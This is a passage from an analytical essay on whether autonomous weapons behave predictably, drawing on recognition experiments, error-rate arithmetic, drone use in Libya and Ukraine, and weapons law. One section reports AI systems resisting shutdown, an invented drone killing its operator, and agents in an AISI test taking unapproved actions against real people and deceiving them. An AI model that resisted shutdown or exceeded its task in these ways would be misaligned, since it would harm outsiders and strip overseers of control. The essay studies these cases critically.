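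Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, adapted detectors to new places and gained between 4 and 23 per cent over training on the original place alone. Their team included the US Army's research laboratory. *ARMOR*'s recovery was nearly complete, but one of its intermediate results shows that a single score can mislead. After training with simulated weather, the detector's average precision under deception was back at 95 or above, but its average confidence in its reports was only 0.36 under one form of deception and 0.14 under the other. A weapon set to attack only when confidence passed 0.5 would have ignored many of the targets the detector correctly found.

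All this weakens the case for treating learned recognition as hopelessly brittle. But the remedies all require someone to think of the change before the weapon encounters it.

### Failures that nobody has listed

UNIDIR's 2021 report *Known Unknowns*, by Holland Michel, is about changes that nobody thinks of. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, but such data are hard to collect in war. According to UNIDIR's summary, the system will therefore suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". In much the same way, an insurer can be certain that some houses will burn this year without knowing which.

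Popular Science's article about the report, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, describes a video from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

Errors of this kind are manageable once someone has seen them. Soldiers who know that their camera confuses trees with people can look out for trees. The article contrasts this with an error that never appeared in testing, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for a group of people. The soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. Holland Michel added that an error can also affect later decisions. If a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area is nearly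 empty of civilians, the people planning the attack may act on the report without knowing it is wrong.

Testers can now easily anticipate many of these failures, such as those caused by camouflage, snow and new camera settings, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong a description of them. Each good experiment identifies another previously unknown failure, but testers can't tell, even from a clean test record, how many remain unknown.

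Wood, who elsewhere calls the mistakes of reliable weapons fairly predictable, has conceded much of this for recognition software trained on data. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a camera system that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons hidden in its training. A guard reviewing the footage would see that the person has no weapon and take no action. If the same software is part of an autonomous weapon, users may be unable to set sensible limits on its use, "because they may not even know what mistakes could occur, or why". There may also be nobody in contact with the weapon to stop it.

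Wood and Rebera argue that experienced commanders with good judgement can still use such weapons without fully understanding them, much as people rely on other people they don't fully understand. This is plausible when the commander has watched the system work many times in similar places. It is less convincing if the maker has recently retrained the recogniser, because the commander's experience is then with a different program. Good judgement also helps less with dangers a commander can't sense in the situation, such as a contrast adjustment inside a camera.

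### Ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles

A weapon can attack many civilian vehicles even if its recognition software is as accurate in the field as in the laboratory. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a group of weapons examines each vehicle once, with enough ammunition to attack every vehicle classified as a tank. The software detects 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. The weapons will attack about 10 tanks (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and 10 civilian vehicles (1,000 × 0.01 = 10). About half of the attacks will therefore hit civilian vehicles, although the software classifies 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly.

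The cause is the same as with the Patriot batteries of 2003, whose radars detected far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. With T tanks, C civilian vehicles, a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F, the share of attacks that are wrong is FC / (DT + FC). The table gives this share for variations of the example.

| Civilian vehicles | False alarm rate | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
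|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 9.9 | 30 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 91% |

A commander can improve the result by choosing a place with less traffic or by raising the software's threshold, which cuts false alarms but makes it miss some tanks. The laboratory results matter here because, as the row for 3 per cent shows, a modest loss of accuracy in an unfamiliar place would triple the number of civilian vehicles attacked. A commander can't predict the false alarm rate from average precision, the score that researchers usually report.

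A weapon that circles over the same traffic would mistakenly attack more civilian vehicles than one that passes once. If it examined each vehicle ten times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake each time, the chance of attacking a given vehicle would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, and it would attack about 96 of the 1,000.

In the original example, the total is fairly predictable. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the weapon will attack between 4 and 16 civilian vehicles about 96 per cent of the time. But nobody can predict which drivers will be attacked, because each of the 1,000 faces the same 1 per cent risk. Wood's comparison between a weapon's known errors and the blast of a bomb does not hold here. A commander who plans to drop a bomb can see who is in danger by looking at the buildings around the aiming point, whereas this weapon endangers everyone on the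 road.

Real mistakes are seldom independent, however. Suppose that the software classifies every civilian vehicle correctly except one model of lorry, which it always classifies as a tank. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are lorries of this model, the false alarm rate is still 1 per cent. Anyone who knows about this error can foresee exactly which civilian vehicles the weapons will attack, and can wait until the lorries have gone. Wood has this case in mind, and he is right about it. A commander who doesn't know about the error can't predict even the number of mistaken attacks, since the next area may contain none of these lorries or a convoy of a hundred.

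Two weapons can have the same average error rate even if a commander can avoid the mistakes of one and cannot foresee those of the other. Testers can find out which kind they have only by sorting the errors by vehicle type and location.

### Whether a weapon might resist being stopped

In all these cases the software does its task, even if badly. Colijn and Podar warn that a weapon might also work against its operators. Their white paper responds to a draft text that states were discussing in Geneva. They think the text wrongly assumes that people will always be able to intervene. One of the nine risks they list is the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In their example, commanders tell an autonomous unit to "defend at all costs". They recall it when tension eases, but it carries on because the recall conflicts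 with its objective.

The example is invented, and the claim rests on a 2015 theoretical paper, *Corrigibility*, by Soares and three co-authors. A program that always takes whichever action it predicts will destroy the most targets will ignore a shutdown command if it could destroy more by continuing, unless its designers build in an incentive to obey. Giving it points for obeying can create another problem. If being shut down scores more points than working, the program's highest-scoring action is to get itself shut down.

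This reasoning is valid for the program it describes, but it applies to a weapon only if the software represents the shutdown command, predicts the command's effect on its goal, and can do something about the command. The recogniser in an anti-tank missile meets none of these conditions. It turns pixels into boxes and scores, and none of its possible outputs means "disregard the recall". Such a missile may still fail to stop because its radio is jammed, because its software has a bug, or because, like the original Harpy, it cannot receive a recall. Engineers can explain these serious problems without a theory of resistance.

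Other parts of the white paper are better supported. Colijn and Podar warn that a recogniser performs worse when conditions change after training, for example when soldiers adopt new uniforms, and the camouflage experiment supports them. But they also conclude that "we can't reliably control Autonomous Weapons Systems", without limiting this to any type. Under the usual definition, their claim would cover the automatic gun on a ship, which a sailor can switch off.

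People who fear disobedient weapons often mention a story told by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission for each attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

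The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied that the test had happened.

A thought experiment can reveal a loophole in a set of rules. If a drone gets points for each site it destroys and loses none for killing its operator, killing the operator may well be the highest-scoring plan. But a thought experiment can't show whether a real training process would find that plan, whether a real drone could carry it out, or whether any air force would write such careless rules. As evidence about weapons, the story is equivalent to Colijn and Podar's invented scenarios.

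### AI agents that exceeded their task

Real tests exist for another kind of system, the AI agent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act on its own over many steps. Most agents run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can attempt a wide range of tasks.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American research group, reported that some language models working on computer tasks interfered with an attempt to shut them down, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a test of this kind and found that the interference stopped once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. At least in that test, conflicting instructions were a more likely explanation than a drive to survive. This is only partly reassuring for a military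 reader, because orders in war often conflict, as when an order to "defend at all costs" is followed by a recall.

*Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a more serious case. AISI ran a test of computer security skills 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unapproved action against real people and organisations on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

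The ten runs were about 8 per cent of the 122, but this rate doesn't apply to agents in general. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took part in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten, and for 17 of the 19 actions. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Some later agents used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that the public versions have. Some tasks were set up wrongly, so the agent had reason to believe there was no permitted way to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in some tasks that were set up correctly. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents understood that they were affecting real people and not a simulation.

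The report describes something narrower than the rebellion that Scientific American's headline suggests. The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought this necessary. The incident is good evidence that a capable agent may exceed its task in ways its operators did not foresee, including by deceiving people. It is no evidence that such an agent will defeat an off switch, since the report describes no resistance to being stopped and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alarm.

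### Whether these findings apply to weapons

Wood and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of AI often doesn't apply to another. In one of their examples, a general complaint of "AI bias" would miss the different faults of two tools offered for use in the war in Ukraine. A program that recognises faces may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. A program that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio calls doesn't have that problem, but may misunderstand a local dialect.

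The argument works well for weapons with last-mile autonomy, which complete an attack after a person has chosen the target or the area. According to Wood and colleagues, concerns about these weapons are generally limited to their reliability, their predictability and how often they hit the wrong thing. The experiments with camouflage and unfamiliar scenes are directly relevant to those concerns because these weapons use the same kind of software. AISI's findings are not directly relevant, because these weapons have no broad goal and very few actions to choose from.

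Behaviour is harder to predict in aircraft that receive a general objective and work out how to achieve it. The German company Helsing recently let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against another flown by a human pilot, while a person on board supervised the software. Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and repeats those that score well. Programs trained this way are good at finding loopholes in scoring rules. The Pentagon's research agency has funded work on this skill in a programme called Gamebreaker, which used AI to find and exploit imbalances in war games.

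A program that exploits a loophole in a combat simulation could therefore learn an unwanted manoeuvre or take a shot no pilot would take, but it would not normally learn to resist shutdown. It can learn that by trial and error only if its simulations include being switched off and it loses points when that happens, and a designer can leave this out or test for it. Colijn and Podar's worry about gamed scores is therefore partly justified for such aircraft, but their stop button problem depends on a further assumption about the training.

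Critics can reply that the line between weapons and general-purpose models is getting thinner. The inference from AISI's agents to military systems gets stronger if armed forces put the same sort of model into weapons, or into the command systems that direct them. Wood and colleagues document some movement in this direction:

- The Pentagon uses GAMECHANGER, an application based on a language model, to search its own rules and policies.
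- Ask Sage, a platform for American government employees, offers language models and agents that can carry out tasks such as coding and data analysis by themselves.
- The German armed forces use iFinder, which searches internal documents and drafts text.
- Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars and social media, answers questions in plain English and can issue alerts.

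None of these fires a weapon. The first three are office tools, and GAMECHANGER is so narrow that Wood and colleagues see few problems with it. MetaConstellation is closer to the fighting, since they expect its recommendations to contribute to strikes. They also point out that, even if agents don't misbehave, an enemy can plant misleading material on the public internet, where language models get most of their training data. Research suggests that as few as 250 planted items can compromise a model.

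Documented cases therefore give more reason to worry about command systems than about the weapons themselves. AISI located the risk in agents that work with privileged access and exceed their authority. It was not writing about armed forces, but an agent on a military network would fit that description. Suppose an officer asks an agent for a list of confirmed targets by six o'clock, and one confirmation is missing. An agent that behaved like the worst of those in AISI's test might complete the list improperly. A person would still have to approve the attack, but might have as little chance to check the list as the Patriot crew had to check their screen. Nobody has reported such a case, and an agent that could only read documents would have much less opportunity to cause one.

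An agent's permissions therefore matter at least as much as the model it runs on. Wood and colleagues complain that the label "AI" obscures this. By the same principle, the good record of older weapons doesn't automatically count in favour of a missile trained on photographs to recognise its targets.

After the incident, AISI concluded that safe containment should not depend on a model's compliance with its limits. Weapon designers can apply the same rule without knowing whether a given system would ever exceed its limits. They can put the arming switch, the boundary of the search area and the timer that ends the mission on separate circuits that the learned software cannot alter. These barriers would hold whether the software had misidentified a tractor or pursued its objective too aggressively, but they would not protect a tractor driver inside the boundary before the timer ran out.

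## Autonomous drones in recent wars and field trials

Few armies or manufacturers disclose what limits they have built into their drones, or how much an operator did in a particular attack. How much to trust a public claim therefore depends on who makes it. An official inquiry can obtain secret reports and question witnesses. An investigator who takes apart a captured drone can learn its capabilities, but not which mode its crew had chosen. Soldiers know what they did, but they may speak for an army that wants money or recruits. Manufacturers know the design best, but they also have the most to gain from describing it favourably.

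### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that autonomous drones were used in war comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. In March 2020 forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, went on the offensive against the army of Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish drone with four rotors that explodes on its target. It weighs 7 kilograms, has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for half an hour.

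Many news reports presented this as the first time a drone had attacked soldiers on its own. But the panel gave the subject barely a paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) noted that the panel never stated whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode. The panel's wording also makes it impossible to tell which weapon hit which convoy, since it refers to remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions.

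The panel also did not say for certain that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu observed in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. A footnote covering the panel's whole account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published articles, social media commentary and the panel's own analysis. It doesn't indicate which of these supports the claim about autonomy.

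The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim, but its own advertising had helped make the claim believable. In 2018 STM promoted the Kargu-2 as an "autonomous" attack drone with both autonomous and manual modes. After the panel's report, STM stopped using the word and stressed that an operator carries out every strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language without changing the drone. In Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021), STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 could launch fully autonomous attacks but said its software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart. If so, the drone already had much of what it needed to pick a target, and a requirement that someone press a button kept it from attacking on its own.

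Federico Borsari, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, reported that an engineer who had worked on the Kargu told him privately in 2023 that the drone was not programmed to attack without supervision. The engineer had less reason to protect STM's image in private than the company had in public, but he was still vouching for his own product. Borsari also wrote that the panel could not provide any evidence of autonomous use, and the panel published none.

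The remaining evidence is that the drone's maker had advertised it as able to attack by itself, and that the drone was in a battle where drones pursued retreating soldiers. This is reason to suspect an autonomous attack, but it does not establish that one occurred.

The panel's list of embargo violations also includes a Harpy, but the panel did not describe any use of it. Any attack with the original version would have been autonomous under the usual definition. The entry drew little notice, perhaps because the Harpy is old and targets radars.

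### What the operators of loitering munitions do

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as needing a person to decide on each attack. The operator picks or confirms the target, watches through the munition's camera and can usually call off the strike, for example if a civilian walks into view.

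All 24 types seem to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight have software that their makers or others say can recognise targets. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead, which is meant for use against people. Bode and Watts conclude that many of the weapons have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets unaided. An official of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Whether such weapons need approval to attack depends on software and policy, which an army could change without outsiders noticing.

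The authors also doubt the value of the operator's approval. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten found a possible target within a minute, the operator would have six seconds to assess each one. The munitions have changed since the 1980s. The original Harpy weighs about 130 kilograms and searches for radars. Many newer types weigh around 10 kilograms, and their makers offer them to infantry for use against vehicles and people, in some cases in cities. Some can be launched from another aircraft, which greatly enlarges the area where a strike might happen.

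A defender of these weapons can reply that the operator of a loitering munition sees the target on video and can wait, whereas a mortar crew usually fires at a place it can't see. Bode and Watts acknowledge this argument but answer that if a munition attacks whatever fits its profile, it is uncertain where it will strike. Their answer holds for the Harpy but is much weaker for a munition whose operator has picked out one truck on the screen.

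The catalogue's main limit is that Bode and Watts relied on brochures, official press releases, news reports and social media. They state that they cannot know whether armies use the autonomous functions in practice. As STM's change of wording shows, a brochure may also reflect what a company thinks will sell. The study is therefore good evidence of what the industry was offering by April 2023, but it provides little evidence of how operators were using these weapons.

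### From the operator's lock to impact

Ukraine has since provided much more evidence from users. Drones there often lose contact with their operators just before striking. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock" for this reason. Russian jamming is only one cause, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through Starlink and can lose its connection when a steep dive points its antenna away from the satellite.

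This is last-mile autonomy, and an attack with it typically goes through five steps.

1. Choice. The operator watches the video from the drone and finds a target, such as a truck.
2. Lock. The operator marks the truck on the screen, and the guidance software records what it looks like and where it is in the picture.
3. Tracking. The software finds the truck again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the right part of the picture.
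4. Loss of signal. Jamming or the drone's own dive cuts off the video and the controls. The operator can no longer see the truck or call off the attack.
5. Impact. The drone keeps tracking and steering until it hits.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an add-on module, the TFL-1, that gives a drone this ability, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of the same interview. Some drones follow a simple programmed routine in the last stage, while others use AI.

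In a hypothetical but plausible case, a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its signal 500 metres from a truck moving at 10 metres a second. The drone needs about 20 seconds to cover that distance, and by then the truck may have moved 200 metres. A drone that flew straight on would miss, but one with a lock can follow the truck. If the truck pulls up beside a bus during those 20 seconds, nobody can stop the attack.

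For those 20 seconds, people have no more control over the drone than over a Harpy, but unlike a Harpy, it isn't searching for a target. A person has already chosen the truck, and much older homing missiles also steer themselves to a target that a person picked. Wood and colleagues regard this use of AI as a fallback for when the operator loses control, and distinguish it from weapons that make the final choice of target themselves, within limits that people set beforehand. Under the select-and-engage definition, a drone that only follows a lock is arguably not autonomous, since the operator selected the target.

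The distinction blurs when the drone loses sight of its target. If the truck drives behind a row of trees and three trucks come out, the software has to select one as the target to follow, and it may choose wrongly for any of the reasons that learned recognition fails in the laboratory. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report from September 2026, said such software compares camera images with preloaded examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

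### Reported hit rates

The most widely quoted comparison comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. She put the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and around 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous guidance. At the midpoint of each range, an army would need on average about seven drones per hit without the guidance (1 ÷ 0.15) and about 1.3 with it (1 ÷ 0.75).

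Bondar's figures are estimates from a war, not the results of a controlled trial, and they are compatible with software that aims no better than a person but keeps working under heavy jamming. Suppose that an operator with a working link hits the target 75 per cent of the time, and that every drone that loses its link without a lock misses. If four drones in five lose the link, only 15 per cent will hit (0.2 × 0.75), and a lock that steers as well as the operator would raise this to 75 per cent. If only one drone in ten loses the link, the same lock raises the rate from 67.5 to 75 per cent. An army that faced little jamming should therefore expect a much smaller gain.

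A caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) gives an even higher success rate, "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, for interceptors, the cheap drones that Ukraine uses to bring down other drones. UNITED24 Media belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative, and "as high as" suggests a best result, which can be misleading. If 20 units each launched 20 interceptors with a true success rate of 70 per cent, there would be about an even chance that at least one unit would record 90 per cent or better by luck. Interceptors also have an easier task than most weapons, because they attack drones against the sky.

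None of these figures measures how predictable the drones are. Bondar's estimate leaves up to 30 per cent of the guided drones unaccounted for. Some may have crashed in a field, and others may have hit the wrong vehicle, which is far more dangerous to people nearby. A useful test would randomly assign drones to fly with or without the lock, in the same sector and week, and record what each one struck, but nobody has published one.

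### Drones that search for their own targets

Some reports describe drones that do more than follow a target they have been locked onto. In June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled attack drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. If this is accurate, at least some of the drones attacked without a person making the final decision. But the targets were large military aircraft at air bases. Such aircraft are hard to mistake for anything else and seldom have civilians nearby.

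An army's account can also differ widely from an outside estimate, as it did after Spiderweb. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but within days Reuters reported that American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Neither count separates out the aircraft hit by drones that had lost contact.

Reports from 2026 suggest that drones are searching larger areas. One expert told UNN that Ukrainian drones use AI to select and recognise targets in practically every published long-range strike on Russian logistics. Another said that an operator can guide a drone to an area and let it search there after the link fails. But he warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that every system now on the battlefield still depends heavily on people, which is consistent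 with AI selecting targets if a person first chooses the road to search.

The evidence about Russian drones comes mostly from Ukraine. In May 2022 Gregory Allen, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged that Russia had probably not yet used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Three years later Ukraine's military intelligence service reported on a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and choose targets by itself. Investigators had found a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor on board. They concluded that the drone probably finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The computer is physical evidence that the drone can process images in flight, but a simple target lock would need the same computer. Ukraine also has an interest in making Russian weapons look advanced and reckless.

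The most serious claim is about an attack on people. UNITED24 Media repeats the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, who told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video link and no way to intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

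UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that a weapon has killed soldiers with no person involved between sensor and attack, but that claim is too broad under the select-and-engage definition. The Patriot that killed an American pilot in 2003 fired in automatic mode, and mines have killed soldiers without anyone's approval for far longer. A flying weapon that uses a camera to look for people would be new.

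Kokhanovskyy said ten drones made perhaps three hits, but he did not explain what happened to the others. Nobody has published video, evidence of wreckage or a second witness's account to confirm this. If he is right, the people who launched the drones did not know what they had attacked until they went to look.

According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how widely the rule applies. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude every drone that finishes its attack without a link to its operator. The army presumably treats the operator's choice of target before the drone locks on as sufficient.

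Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of keeping a person in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast machine. The conduct of the Patriot crews in 2003 supports his view. His objection applies less to the target lock, because the operator has to find the truck before the software does anything, so there is no recommendation to defer to.

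### Trials of aircraft and boats

Armed forces are also testing machines with more freedom than any of these drones. On three flights in May and June 2025, for example, Helsing's Centaur software flew a Saab Gripen E in simulated long-range combat. Wood and colleagues, who rely on Helsing's account, describe the software as fully autonomous during the test. According to Saab's announcement, however, in the early flights Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft into position and then signalled to the pilot on board to fire. The trial therefore did not show the software deciding on its own to shoot.

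Helsing also claimed that Centaur could gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. Thirty years in one day is about 11,000 times faster than real time, so many simulated fights presumably run at once. All that experience is simulated, and three real flights are very few to check it against. Even if all three had gone perfectly, a true failure rate of up to 63 per cent would be compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63). Helsing and Saab didn't publish a record of errors.

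Boeing's Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma belong to a new class of uncrewed aircraft. Developers intend most aircraft in this class to fly as "wingmen" directed by a human pilot. Wood and colleagues expect the pilot's task to become harder as the number of aircraft grows. They also expect armed forces to start treating the pilot as the slow part of the system and to look for ways to reduce the pilot's role.

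Trials at sea have gone wrong more publicly. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an autonomous boat had stalled because of a software fault during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix it, a second boat, from another company, ran into it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, though he was rescued. A person familiar with the incidents blamed human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and other suppliers' autonomy software.

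In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported further failures involving products of the American company Anduril. During a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the company's software stopped accepting commands and idled in the water. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Anduril's Altius loitering munition in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

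Anduril's argument has some merit, because engineers learn little from a trial in which nothing fails. None of these accidents involved choosing targets, either. But the poor communication between different suppliers' software fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The boats that idled failed safely, unlike the one under tow.

Helsing and Saab announced the Centaur flights themselves, but the boat failures became public because journalists obtained videos and documents. Company announcements therefore overrepresent successes and leaks overrepresent failures, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate.

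### Evidence for and against continuity

The claims differ greatly in how well outsiders can check them.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link | Official inquiry, with partly confidential sources | Whether any of them did, and whether they hurt anyone |
| Ukrainian drones finish attacks after losing their signal | Soldiers, officials and manufacturers, all in agreement | How often they hit the wrong thing |
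| Spiderweb drones attacked aircraft on detecting them | Statement by the attacking side | How many hits happened this way |
| Russia's V2U can choose its own targets | Inspection by the enemy | How its operators use it |
| Ten drones attacked soldiers near Bakhmut unsupervised | One engineer's account | Who else can confirm it, and what happened to most of the drones |
| Centaur flew a fighter in mock combat | Statements by its makers | How often it made mistakes |
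| Autonomous boats collided in a Navy test | Video obtained by journalists | How often such boats fail |

The best-supported claim is that Ukrainian drones finish attacks on targets chosen by a person, and it also fits the continuity view most easily. These drones resemble older homing missiles, with a camera in place of a radar or heat sensor. Borsari argues that weapons remain largely predictable when they have narrow sets of targets and little clutter around them, and the bombers attacked in Operation Spiderweb are a good example of such targets. He also wrote that there was no evidence of weapons that keep learning in battle, and none of the later reports describes one.

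Reports of wider searches weaken the view somewhat. Wide searches are not new, since the Harpy has searched large areas for decades. But a radar emits a signal that few civilian objects share, while a lorry carrying shells may look the same as one carrying food. Operators who let a drone choose among lorries along 50 kilometres of road therefore need to know that only the army uses that road. They may be sure of this near the front, where civilians have left, but they can be less sure the further the drone flies from it.

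A little more evidence would strengthen the case that armies already use drones against people without supervision, but it is hard to obtain. A drone destroys itself when it attacks, and the wreckage looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. A log of the radio link could show whether someone did, but the army that launched the drone keeps it. Anews, a Turkish news channel, noted in November 2026 that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in an attack. That month Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups cited growing reports of testing and deployment but did not describe any cases. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

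If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut could not know whether the drones would hit a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. The closest precedent would then be the minefield rather than the ship's gun. The drones would not be entirely new, but they would resemble a weapon that most states have agreed to give up.

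## How predictable a weapon must be under the law, and what governments have agreed

Most states have joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. People who use autonomous weapons therefore have to follow the general rules of international humanitarian law. Many of those rules come from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey are not parties to it, though its most basic rules bind every state as customary law.

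None of these rules sets a required level of predictability for a weapon. But before an attack, a commander must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander can't make these judgements without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

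### Predictable enough for the mission

Wood argues that a weapon's legality depends on the particular attack, so it only needs to be predictable enough for that mission. The less sure commanders are of how a weapon will behave, the fewer lawful uses they have for it. They can reduce the doubt by restricting what it may engage or by choosing different ordnance, and must then weigh the remaining doubt against what is at stake. Wood thinks even a highly limited system may be lawful in a critical operation, where failure could lead to strategic calamity.

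Some of the law does apply to weapons themselves. Under the Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. States that have joined the Protocol must also review new weapons before using them. Wood accepts these rules but doubts that they prohibit existing or near-future autonomous weapons, because nearly every operation has some area where a commander could use one lawfully.

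Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood relies on this standard, known as the Rendulic rule after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. Rendulic had devastated northern Norway, believing that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his belief was reasonable given what he knew.

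Under this rule, a commander who relies on careful tests has probably not broken the law if the weapon kills civilians because of an error the tests missed. "Predictable enough" in the legal sense means that the commander's belief about the weapon was reasonable, and a reasonable belief may still be far from the weapon's true error rate.

The standard is also harder to meet in some wars than in others. Wood regards telling targets from civilians as largely a matter of recognising objects when armies wear uniforms and use tanks. In a civil war, fighters may wear ordinary clothes and civilians may carry rifles for protection. He accepts that it would then be practically impossible for a machine to tell them apart when no fighting is going on, but points out that soldiers can't either. The law often requires both to hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. A machine might recognise a person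 aiming a rifle but would miss a lookout with a telephone, so Wood suggests that a cautiously programmed machine would treat such people as civilians.

### The command post

Wood illustrates his standard with an imagined enemy command post in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there alongside the soldiers, and an office building next door holds a few dozen people during working hours. The post is so important that he supposes up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can use either of two weapons:

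- A guided bomb would destroy the building and kill everyone inside, with a small risk to the office next door.
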